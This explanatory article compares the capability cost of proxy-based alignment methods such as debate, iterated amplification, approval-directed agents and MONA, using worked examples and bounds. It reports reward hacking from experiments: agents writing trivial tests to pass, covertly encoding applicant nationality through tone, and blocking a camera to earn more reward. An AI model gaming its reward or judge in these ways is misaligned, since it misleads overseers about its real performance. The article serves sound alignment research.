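# The capability cost of training AI on proxies for human judgement: debate, iterated amplification and their rivals

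## What is being compared, and how the cost is measured

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, a proxy for human judgement is a training signal that stands in for what humans would endorse. Examples include the verdict of a person who has heard two AI systems argue, or a prediction of what an expert would conclude after a day's thought. Developers use these proxies because much of what they want from an AI system cannot be measured directly. For example, no program can check whether legal advice was wise in the way it can check the answer to a sum. Several well-known proposals for building advanced AI safely, including debate and iterated amplification, depend on such proxies.

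A system that learns to satisfy a judge could end up less capable than one that learns from the result itself, and it could also learn to fool the judge. The capability cost of a proxy is how much worse, slower or more expensive the proxy-trained system is than a system trained directly on the goal with the same resources.

### One job, four methods

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to improve its billing software, which is slow and now and then charges a customer twice.

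An agent that uses direct goal-based reasoning works out which of the available changes would best achieve the stated goal, and makes that change. If rewriting the database code gives the fastest and most accurate billing, the agent rewrites it, whether or not anyone at the company could understand its reasons. The closest current practice is training on the goal, in which developers reward a model for the actual result. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. When a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained is called the policy.

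An approval-directed agent instead predicts, for each change it might make, the rating that a particular person, such as the company's head engineer, would give after thinking about the change at length. It then makes the change with the highest expected rating. The engineer is the judge, which some papers call the "overseer". A model can also be the judge, and when its verdict supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Either way, the judge rates the proposed action before anyone knows how it turns out, so an excellent change gets a poor rating if the judge cannot see its merit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern form of the idea from Google DeepMind, in which the reward for each step depends partly on how useful the judge expects the step to be later, but not on anything that happens afterwards.

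Debate helps the human judge by having two models argue. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. For example, one copy of the model might propose the database rewrite, and the other might object that it would drop half-finished payments. The engineer, who would never have spotted the problem alone, then has to decide only whether the objection is right. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, the company can use the opening answer without running the debate. To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed.

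Iterated amplification helps the judge by splitting up the work. The engineer breaks the job into smaller questions (which queries are slow, what else depends on them, what happens to a payment in progress), copies of the model answer them, and she combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce, in one go, the answer she reached with that help or, in some versions, an answer she would approve of with the same help. She repeats the exercise with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the end point of the first, imitative version as a vast tree of humans who pass subquestions to one another. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model size and training time. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, named this tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", because every human in it has a further tree to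 consult.

### How an agent reasons, and what reward shaped it

Discussions of these methods often conflate how an agent reasons when it acts with what reward it learned from. An agent may look for whatever achieves the goal or for whatever its judge would rate highest. The early arguments about approval-directed agents concern this reasoning. Experiments vary the reward, because that is what experimenters control.

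How a model is trained does not settle how it plans. A model trained only on an engineer's ratings may still plan many steps towards some end of its own, while one trained to pass tests may rely on habits that involve no planning. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise give for multi-step schemes against the judge, but they do not claim that the trained agent will have no such schemes, since it could have picked them up from another part of its training. A short-sighted reward also does not necessarily produce short-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one token (roughly, one word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

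Debate deliberately leaves a wide gap between how an agent reasons and what it is rewarded for. Irving and colleagues stress that debate does not restrict the structure of the agents, so a debater may reason towards the goal, simulate the judge, or do anything else that wins. They hoped that at equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone, debaters would be about as strong as agents trained with no safety measures, which would make the capability cost about zero. An agent that picks its actions by their predicted rating lacks this freedom, because that rule determines how it chooses.

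Training on the goal is therefore only a stand-in for direct goal-based reasoning. It is a fair stand-in on a set of mathematics problems, where RLVR has pushed the model towards whatever reasoning gets the answer right. If a model trained on a proxy does worse on those problems than one trained with RLVR, that is decent evidence that using the proxy lost some capability. Training on the goal is a much poorer stand-in when an agent's task is to run a company's software for a year.

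Researchers can measure the cost only on tasks with known right answers, where nobody needs the proxy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge this about their own work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They train on mathematics, withhold the correct answers from the judge and the debaters, and use those answers only to score the results and to train an RLVR model for comparison. Applying a cost measured this way to legal advice is an inference, and they warn that subjective tasks may behave differently.

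### Competitiveness, overheads and walls

How much a method's cost matters depends on what rival developers are building. Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A form of debate that took fifty times the usual computing power could produce a superb system without being training-competitive. An agent that needed little computing power to learn from a weak judge could be training-competitive but of little use.

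A finer division separates cost, performance and date. A cost-competitive system costs no more to build and run than its rivals, a performance-competitive one does the relevant tasks about as well, and a date-competitive one is ready about as soon. It covers running costs, which matter if every answer needs several copies of a model, and also a method that is cheap and performs well but is ready three years after its rivals.

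Much of the literature calls all of this the alignment tax. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing power needed to make sure that a system is aligned, plus any lost performance, relative to an unaligned alternative. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax, which correspond fairly well to performance, cost and date. His example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings. He roughly guesses that the extra work cost 5–20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time, and about three by the time he wrote.

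*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) holds the level of safety fixed and measures the capability lost in reaching it, either in points on a set of tests or as the equivalent amount of training compute. Both use a model without the safety training as the baseline. Measuring the capability cost of a proxy requires a different comparison, between two copies of the same starting model, one trained on the proxy and the other on the goal. The difference matters because a before-and-after tax can easily be negative. For example, Leike's essay reports that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, but this doesn't show what training on the goal would have achieved.

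Leike prefers to express the performance tax as extra computation at the time of use. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computation to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T per cent. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike gives a tax of 40 per cent for writing four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as he does in the two-answer example, gives 30 per cent. The size of tax that people can accept varies enormously. Leike thinks that 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since if the research would otherwise take 1 per cent of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise that to 11 per cent.

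A wall is a level of performance that a method cannot pass however large its training budget, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. The LessWrong entry describes an extreme version, "Max Tax", in which alignment takes away all of a system's performance, but a wall can occur at any level. For example, a method might keep up with goal training at an overhead of 3 per cent on every task that the judge can follow, and fail on all the others. An overhead and a wall look the same at a single budget, so an experimenter has to train at several budgets and see whether the gap with goal training closes.

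### Three losses in one number

A gap found in an experiment can have at least three causes. The proxy may lower the best performance that even a perfect learner could reach, because judges cannot reward merit they cannot see. Learning may be less efficient, because noisy verdicts teach less per example and two debaters take more training than one. The policy may also learn to raise the judge's reward without improving its real performance, or even while worsening it, which is usually called reward hacking.

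Some invented numbers help here. Let a set of hidden tests score each version of the billing agent out of 100.

- G = 80: the agent trained on the goal.
- B = 77: the best agent possible under the proxy, one that learned perfectly from a judge it never fooled.
- H = 75: the agent that honest learning reaches with the time and computing power available.
- F = 70: the agent the company actually gets, which has discovered that the head engineer trusts changes with long, confident comments.

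The total cost is then

G − F = (G − B) + (B − H) + (H − F) = 3 + 2 + 5 = 10.

B and H cancel, so the sum is correct whatever their values, but it is only an accounting identity. Learning theorists break down a model's error in a similar way. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) splits it into a part due to the limits of the class of models, a part due to learning from a finite sample, and a part due to imperfect optimisation. There is no separate term for gaming, because the theory assumes that the training signal measures the right thing.

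Separating the three losses is still useful because they call for different remedies. More training should shrink the two-point loss between B and H, so that loss behaves like an overhead. It won't reduce the three-point loss between G and B, which is a wall as long as the company keeps the same judge. It may widen the five-point loss between H and F, since a longer run gives the policy more time to find the judge's weaknesses.

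Any of the parts can be negative. In the sum above, G is the score of a real agent that learned imperfectly, while B is an ideal score. Suppose a perfect learner on the goal would have scored 84. On a like-for-like comparison, the loss of ceiling is then 84 − 77 = 7. Honest learning falls 2 points short of its ceiling under the proxy and 4 points short under the goal, so the learning part is −2, and the sum becomes 7 − 2 + 5 = 10. The total is unchanged, but in this version the proxy is easier to learn from than the goal.

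Measured gaps can also be negative. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer, after training on labels from a weaker model. For one training method, the average gap to a model trained on the correct labels was −0.11 points, slightly in favour of the weak labels. On data from a new domain, the gap to a model trained on that domain's correct labels was 5.45 points. Only 0.23 of those points came from the weak labels, and the rest came from training on one kind of data and testing on another. A model trained on correct labels from the original domain would have lost those remaining points too.

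It also matters what "trained on the goal" means, because the reward may be a flawed measure of the goal. In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the approval-trained agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on held-out tests. The ordinary agent had been writing some of its own tests and had learned to write easy ones. The result looks like a negative capability cost, but the ordinary agent was trained on a flawed reward.

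Experiments seldom give all four scores. Nobody can train B, and H is hard to observe because learning and gaming happen at the same time. Researchers usually track real performance throughout a run instead, and treat the drop from its peak to its final value as the loss from gaming. This probably underestimates the loss, since a policy can begin to exploit its judge while its real skill is still rising, which lowers the peak too. The method also requires the correct answers. A developer without them cannot tell when performance peaked, and has to accept the policy from the end of the run.

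### The share of the gap that a method closes

Most of the measurements come as a ratio. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models at OpenAI on labels from much weaker ones, as an analogy for humans who supervise systems cleverer than themselves. They defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

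"Weak" is the weak supervisor's score. "Weak-to-strong" is the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is its score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the head engineer would score 60 doing the billing work herself, the agent in the example has a PGR of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5.

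The performance gap recovered (PGR) depends heavily on the choice of floor. Kenton and colleagues also report a PGR, but their floor is a policy trained with the same judge and no opponent, so their figure of 45 per cent measures what debate adds to judge-only training. The original definition uses the judge model's own score on the problems as the floor, which would give about 76 per cent for the same runs. Both floors are legitimate, so PGRs from different papers can't be compared without checking which floor each paper used.

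The ratio is also unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close, because a point of noise is then a large share of the gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid wherever the weak model outscores the ceiling. The formula includes neither B nor H, so a PGR of 0.5 could mean either that the judge cannot recognise good work or that the policy has learned to fool the judge.

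## When actions are rewarded for what the judge can foresee

A judge who cannot recognise good work lowers an agent's performance even if the agent never exploits her mistakes. In the billing example, the loss was the three-point gap between the agent trained on the goal and the best agent possible under the head engineer's approval. Paul Christiano pointed out this loss in the 2014 essay in which he proposed approval-directed agents.

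### The lesser of two abilities

*Approval directed agents* uses the example of a chess-playing agent that picks the moves its judge believes are good, whether or not they are. Christiano concluded that the weaker of the agent and the judge limits how good the decisions can be, because the agent acts only on what looks good to both.

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, "Move 37" of their second game, that top players thought was a blunder. They recognised it as brilliant only after the game. AlphaGo could learn to play this move because it was rewarded for winning, which the rules of Go define perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues think that learning such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained on human approval of each move.

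The limit is strictest when the agent can predict its judge perfectly. If the judge gives a 1 to the action she thinks best and a 0 to everything else, the agent does exactly what she would have told it to do, so she saves time but gets no better decisions than her own.

Christiano's most ambitious answer to this is that the judge can improve along with the agent. A person starts by judging a weak agent, then consults that agent while judging a stronger one, and so on. For this to work, the early judges must approve of the move to better judges and recognise real improvements. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he says there are grounds for optimism as long as the human and the AI together are smart enough to evaluate the AI's actions. Iterated amplification and HCH depend on this assumption, but his argument doesn't show that it holds. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*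 treats the agents and the amplification procedure as separate foundations of Christiano's programme, so one can like the agents and still doubt amplification.

Christiano also expected approval to provide the benefits of goals in most situations. An engineer who wants correct bills will give high ratings to changes that she expects to produce them, so an agent that seeks her approval will usually have to work out which changes do. It could even use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people value from their behaviour, and then act on those values. Christiano argues that in the long run the agent should earn at least as much approval as this simple strategy would. But this only sets a minimum for the approval that the agent earns. If the agent infers that the engineer wants fast billing, and finds a fast design that she can't follow, she will still rate it poorly.

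Christiano conceded that goals have an advantage because data on what causes what is far more plentiful than data on what a user approves of. The company's logs may record thousands of software changes and what happened to the bills after each one, but very few of the engineer's considered ratings. He replied that the agent needs only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as "she approves of actions that lead to the outcomes she wants", and can learn the rest by observing causes, effects and human behaviour. He also gave a case where approval data was easier to get. He had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model on them.

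This reply is convincing for routine decisions. A shortage of ratings slows learning, and more ratings would fix that. However, the hypothesis that the engineer approves of whatever leads to good outcomes is least accurate for changes whose merits she can't see, and more ratings from her won't help with those.

### How long the judge should think

Thinking for longer makes the judge better, which raises the limit, but it can also make her harder to predict. Christiano worried that someone who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what the judge would say after a few hours of ordinary thought, because that should not take her far from her usual values and beliefs.

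A judge may need only a few hours to evaluate many decisions. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that nobody could evaluate a whole future spanning billions of years without becoming radically wiser. To rate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the judge needs to know everything the system knows, but no more than that.

His example is an agent that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the judge will have at least as much evidence as the agent and will think for at least as long, the agent loses nothing by seeking her approval, because predicting what she will conclude is as good a guide as predicting where the diamond is. The agent does lose something when it has evidence that she lacks, for example because it has read all of the billing code and she has read only a summary.

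Training makes this harder to avoid, because if developers want examples of considered judgement to train on, someone has to think the questions through. Christiano suggests having people interact with existing AI systems for about a week, but he calls it a big open question whether this would leave them well enough informed.

Even a well-informed judge can mislead an agent if her ratings don't reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that the judge knows whether it will. If she always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01. The agent therefore crosses, accepting a 1 per cent chance of disaster to save a little time.

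A better scale fixes this. If a collapse earns 0, a safe crossing 1 and a detour 0.995, the detour rates higher than crossing, which still has an expected rating of 0.99. Alternatively, the judge could rate each decision by what the agent knew at the time, and mark down a crossing that was safe only by luck. Christiano notes that the judge will do this better if she understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

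### What an error in judgement can cost

A short calculation shows how much a judge's mistakes can cost when they are all small. Let V(a) be the true value of an action a, and J(a) the value that the judge assigns to it. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every available action. Let a* be the action that is really best, and b the action with the highest judged value, which is the one the agent takes. Then

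V(b) ≥ J(b) − e ≥ J(a*) − e ≥ V(a*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the judge's error. The middle step holds because no action has a higher judged value than b. So choosing by judgement loses at most 2e.

The loss can be twice the engineer's largest error. Suppose a database rewrite is worth 80 and a small patch is worth 70, but she judges both to be worth 75. Each judgement is off by only 5, yet the agent may break the tie in favour of the patch and lose 10.

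If the agent also mispredicts her ratings by up to d, the same argument gives a maximum loss of 2(e + d). The "lesser of two abilities" is therefore too optimistic an estimate, because an agent that predicts its judge poorly can do worse than the judge would have done alone. However, e overstates the danger, because an error that applies equally to every action does no harm. An engineer who overrates every change by 20 points still ranks the changes correctly.

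The bound depends on limiting the judge's error for every available action. Limiting her average error, which is what a developer can usually measure, gives no such guarantee. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible actions. The judge rates 999 of them exactly right, and the best of those is worth 80. The last one is worth nothing, but she rates it 100. Her average error is only 0.1, which would give a maximum loss of 0.2 if used in the bound, but the agent takes the worthless action and loses 80.

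With n actions and an average error of m, we can guarantee only that the loss is at most n × m, or 100 in this example. (The loss can't exceed the judge's combined error on a* and b, which can't exceed her total error, n × m.) The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the agent considers more options, and an agent that searches for high ratings is good at finding the option that the judge overrates most. A developer's estimate of m may also be wrong for a stronger agent, because it comes from actions that earlier agents proposed, and the stronger agent will propose different ones.

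### Why a policy can surpass its judge

The "minimum" claim could mean that the agent will be no better at the job than the judge is, or only that it will be no better than the judge can recognise. Christiano's reasoning supports the second, weaker claim, since an action only has to look good to the judge. The two claims differ a great deal when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Suppose the engineer has a 20 per cent chance of finding the right fix for a billing fault, and each of the agent's proposals has the same chance of being right. She is much better at checking fixes, passing 95 per cent of the right ones and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the agent makes ten independent proposals and the company adopts one at random from those she passes, the company gets a right fix about 77 per cent of the time, nearly four times her own rate.

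More proposals will raise that figure, but not above 83 per cent. Out of every 100 proposals, she will pass on average 19 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and 19 out of 23 is 83 per cent. This limit is a wall in the sense used earlier, though it is far above her own performance. It assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of hers. If training teaches the agent which wrong fixes she tends to pass, the limit will fall.

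Farquhar and colleagues build on the premise that evaluating plans is easier than generating and executing them, which they assert but don't measure. How much easier it is depends on the task. The premise is very plausible for a proof or code with good tests, but less so for a ten-year business strategy, where a critic may need to know nearly as much as the strategist.

A policy can also become more accurate than its judge when her errors are random. If the engineer misjudges one change in five at random, a policy trained on thousands of her ratings can learn the pattern behind them without learning the errors. But if she always misjudges the same kind of change, the policy learns that mistake as part of the pattern.

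In weak-to-strong experiments in 2023, Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker model. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes this to the strong model's better internal representations. These already capture some of what makes an answer correct, so the weak labels mainly serve to specify the task.

Later results are uneven. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model already knows how to answer, so that training could use the weak labels selectively. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this method recovered 65 per cent of the performance gap on science questions, 35 per cent on commonsense questions about short texts, and 15 per cent on yes-or-no questions about a passage. With Qwen-1.8B, a stronger supervisor, it recovered 71, 45 and 41 per cent. A rival method, which adds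 a training term that makes the strong model more confident in its own answers, recovered −11 per cent on the yes-or-no questions with GPT-2 as the supervisor, meaning that the strong model did worse than its supervisor.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a student trained on weak labels to learn less than it would from correct ones, even when it beats its supervisor. In the paper's framework, training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges on the truth as the data grow. Both the model's original training data and the weak labels are biased, and combining them doesn't generally remove the bias.

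Weak-to-strong experiments also test an easier situation than the one that worries safety researchers. The weak supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, and no policy is searching for answers that the supervisor will overrate. A policy trained under that kind of pressure can still improve overall, as one did in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but the weak-to-strong results don't guarantee it.

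### MONA: foresight from the judge alone

Christiano's agent consults its predictions of approval whenever it acts. Farquhar and colleagues built a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). "Myopic" means that training optimizes only the reward for the current step, and "non-myopic approval" means that the judge looks further ahead.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan of two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches this kind of plan because the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier decision to make them easy.

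In MONA, the agent may receive an immediate reward from the environment after each action. The judge adds a second reward, her estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The developers update the agent on each step separately, so nothing that happens later can reinforce an earlier action.

The two objectives are easy to compare. In situation s₀, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a₀ that maximises

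r(s₀, a₀) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …],

while MONA favours the action that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + A(s₀, a₀).

Here r is the immediate reward, E is an average over what might happen next, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and A is the judge's approval. MONA replaces all the real future rewards with a single forecast by the judge.

If the forecast is perfect, the agent loses no capability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent is optimal when A equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect. They also prove that if A is instead the future reward that some expert, who need not be optimal, would collect by taking over after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. The agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so its choice is at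 least as good as the expert's own. At the next step it can improve on the expert again.

This is another way for a policy to surpass the person who supplies its reward, but the theorem requires the forecasts to be exactly right. If each forecast can be wrong by e, the 2e bound applies at every step, and over T steps the agent could fall as much as 2eT below the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning is not tied to an expert. With good optimisation it will usually collect more of the measured reward than MONA, and the difference is a capability cost of MONA wherever the measured reward is what people want.

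### What MONA gained and lost in tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In two of these, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, performed two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have solved the problems too well for training to show much effect. When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. This explains the MONA agent's lower measured reward and better held-out scores, mentioned earlier.

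Scores on the loan task show what MONA gave up. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is roughly what the MONA agent got. The ordinary agent scored higher because it learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or colder tone depending on nationality, and then to act on the tone.

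Whether MONA lost any capability here depends on the goal. For a lender who wanted only to predict the labels, it lost up to 0.6 of a possible 1. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and by that standard it lost almost nothing.

The loan task provides less evidence about the value of approval. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The agent behaved much as before and kept covertly conveying nationality through its tone. Because reversing the judge's signal changed so little, MONA's success in this task probably comes from the short horizon.

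The third environment, Camera Dropbox, tests foresight more directly. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data that the original team released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and a perfect judge, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent.

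When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the judge's forecasts, the agent did the intended task less reliably. They could recover good performance by letting the agent optimise over a horizon of several steps of real reward before approval took over. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance with no cheating. But a longer horizon also makes cheating easier to learn, so a developer with a poor judge has less room for error. Small errors matter in a task like this because, under the 2eT bound, an error of 0.01 per forecast over 50 steps gives a worst-case loss of 1, which is the whole reward for the first box.

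Without any approval, the agent could solve the task only with a longer horizon, but it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval. In this environment, approval mainly helped the agent solve the task, while most of the safety came from the short horizon.

One remedy for poor foresight is to let the judge see what happens, but when the researchers tried a version of this in the loan task, nationality returned to the decisions. They based approval on the decision that a separate, frozen copy of the model made from the summary, and the agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone swayed that copy. They also describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the cautious end, the judge approves only of actions that would help her finish the task herself, which rules out plans that she could evaluate but not carry out. At the other end, she watches the whole episode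 and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In between, she predicts how useful the action will be to the agent in finishing the task, and the researchers expect this will often be the right choice.

Heath's follow-up replaced the perfect judge in Camera Dropbox with one that had to learn. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run Heath reports, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

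The drop from 99.9 to 11.9 per cent is poor evidence that a realistic judge reduces competence, because that run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most of the settings had a single run. Heath attributes the result to too little training, and points out that an agent which fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The experiment does not show whether longer training would bring back the competence, the cheating or both.

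MONA resembles the way developers already train chatbots on human ratings of single responses, which is also short-sighted optimisation of approval. It reduces capability when an agent works over many steps and a developer could have rewarded it for the final result. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the harm from reward hacking is still limited and developers can probably detect it. They present MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer follow.

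### Approved steps and correct answers in mathematics

Mathematics allows a fairer comparison between approval and results, because a person can check each line of a solution and a program can check the final answer. Researchers call feedback on each line "process supervision" and feedback on the final answer "outcome supervision".

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared training on final answers with training on approved steps, using school-level word problems. Both methods produced about the same number of wrong final answers, and training on final answers needed less labelling. But models trained that way more often reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) used harder competition problems and found a clear advantage for step labels. However, it used those labels to train a reward model that picked the best of many finished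 solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Neither result suggests that approving steps makes a model worse at mathematics, as one would expect when the judge can see whether a step is valid. But a valid step can still be useless, and a judge who must predict whether an unfamiliar approach will work faces the same difficulty as the Go players who watched Move 37.

Step ratings do not provide MONA's protection either. In all three MONA environments, ordinary agents received the same step-by-step rewards as the MONA agents and still cheated. Farquhar and colleagues explain that if training still credits earlier steps with later rewards, it favours a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, and such a process can include a hidden scheme.

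Step labels are also expensive. A cheaper method is to score a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. This needs no human judge, but the step reward then depends on outcomes, which MONA rules out. Another method is to use labels from weak models and discard the unreliable ones. *DC-W2S* tries this for reasoning in biology.

Developers of reasoning models have tended to reward final answers rather than individual steps. In its 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that steps were hard to define in general reasoning, automatic labels were not good enough, human labels did not scale, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek instead trained R1's mathematical reasoning by checking its final answers, although it still thought step-level models were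 useful for choosing among finished solutions.

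## When hard questions are split into parts a human can answer

If an agent can only be as good as its judge can recognise, a better judge would allow a better agent. Iterated amplification aims to improve the judge by letting her give parts of a hard question to copies of the model. This allows a better agent only if people can split the questions that matter and recombine the answers without losing too much.

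### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a training loop. Suppose the human is the billing company's engineer and the question is "Is it safe to rewrite the database code?"

1. The engineer asks the current model a simpler question, such as "Which other programs read this database?" She sees the answer before she chooses her next question.
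2. After a set number of subquestions, she answers the original question.
3. Developers train the model to give her final answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The improved model replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

At first the model answers at random, so the engineer can answer only the questions she could answer alone. The model learns to copy those answers. She can then rely on it for simple subquestions, which lets her answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. To save her time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how she splits questions and combines answers. This second model produces the examples that the main model learns from.

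DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself Go and chess in a similar loop. It searched ahead with its current network, trained the network to imitate the results, and searched again with the improved network. But AlphaZero's play could be scored by whether it won, and amplification has no such outside score. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the engineer splits the question and combines the answers to its parts, so if she never asks about refunds, the finished model's answers will probably leave them out too.

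The loop above uses imitation. In the approval version, the engineer uses the same help to rate answers the model proposes, and her rating is the reward. Christiano and colleagues tested only imitation but suspected that many important applications would use a reward. The approval version lets the model give answers that she could recognise as good but would never have found. It also trains the model to find answers that she overrates. Imitation doesn't create that pressure, but the model still copies her mistakes, and its training target is limited to what she can produce with help.

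### HCH and the size of the tree

Let M₀ be the untrained model, and let Amp(M) stand for the engineer working with copies of a model M. If training copied her answers perfectly, the successive models would be

M₁ = Amp(M₀), M₂ = Amp(M₁), M₃ = Amp(M₂), …

M₀ is no help, so M₁ is as good as the engineer alone. M₂ is as good as an engineer who can consult engineers working alone. M₃ is as good as an engineer whose helpers have helpers of their own, and each further round adds another level to the tree. At HCH, the tree of humans introduced earlier, another round would change nothing, so M = Amp(M).

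Nobody could afford to run a tree like this with real people. If each person asks three subquestions and the tree has 10 levels below the top, the number of questions to answer (the "nodes" of the tree) is

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573.

At 15 minutes per node, a single answer would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work.

Training after each round avoids nearly all of this. However deep the tree has become, a new example needs only one split, because the three helpers already answer directly. Suppose developers want 1,000 examples in each round. Building up to this tree takes 11 rounds, and therefore 11,000 splits, whereas answering 1,000 questions with complete trees would take 88.6 million. The finished model also answers in one go, so it costs no more to run than any other model of its size. (Debate saves work differently, by following a single path down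 the tree.)

The saving depends on whether one model can learn to do the work of the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues admit that splitting an interesting problem into parts can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But they don't expect the trained model to reproduce the tree internally, and they note that it is free to find its own shortcuts. If it can't find them, its answers will be worse than the engineer's, and she will start the next round with worse helpers.

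### How errors add up

A smaller tree, with three levels below the top, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes. If each node is 99 per cent reliable, mistakes are independent, and the final answer needs every node to be right, the chance of a correct answer is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

For the tree with 88,573 nodes, the chance is effectively zero. Getting it back to 67 per cent would require each node to go wrong only about once in 220,000 attempts.

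Training after each round doesn't remove this problem, because the model learns from answers that already contain errors from the levels below. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of it. Their model was always a little less accurate than the helped system it imitated, and that system lost a little accuracy with each extra level because it needed several correct answers from the level below.

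The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a person who gets an odd answer can ask again. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, turned this into a voting rule. They sample answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

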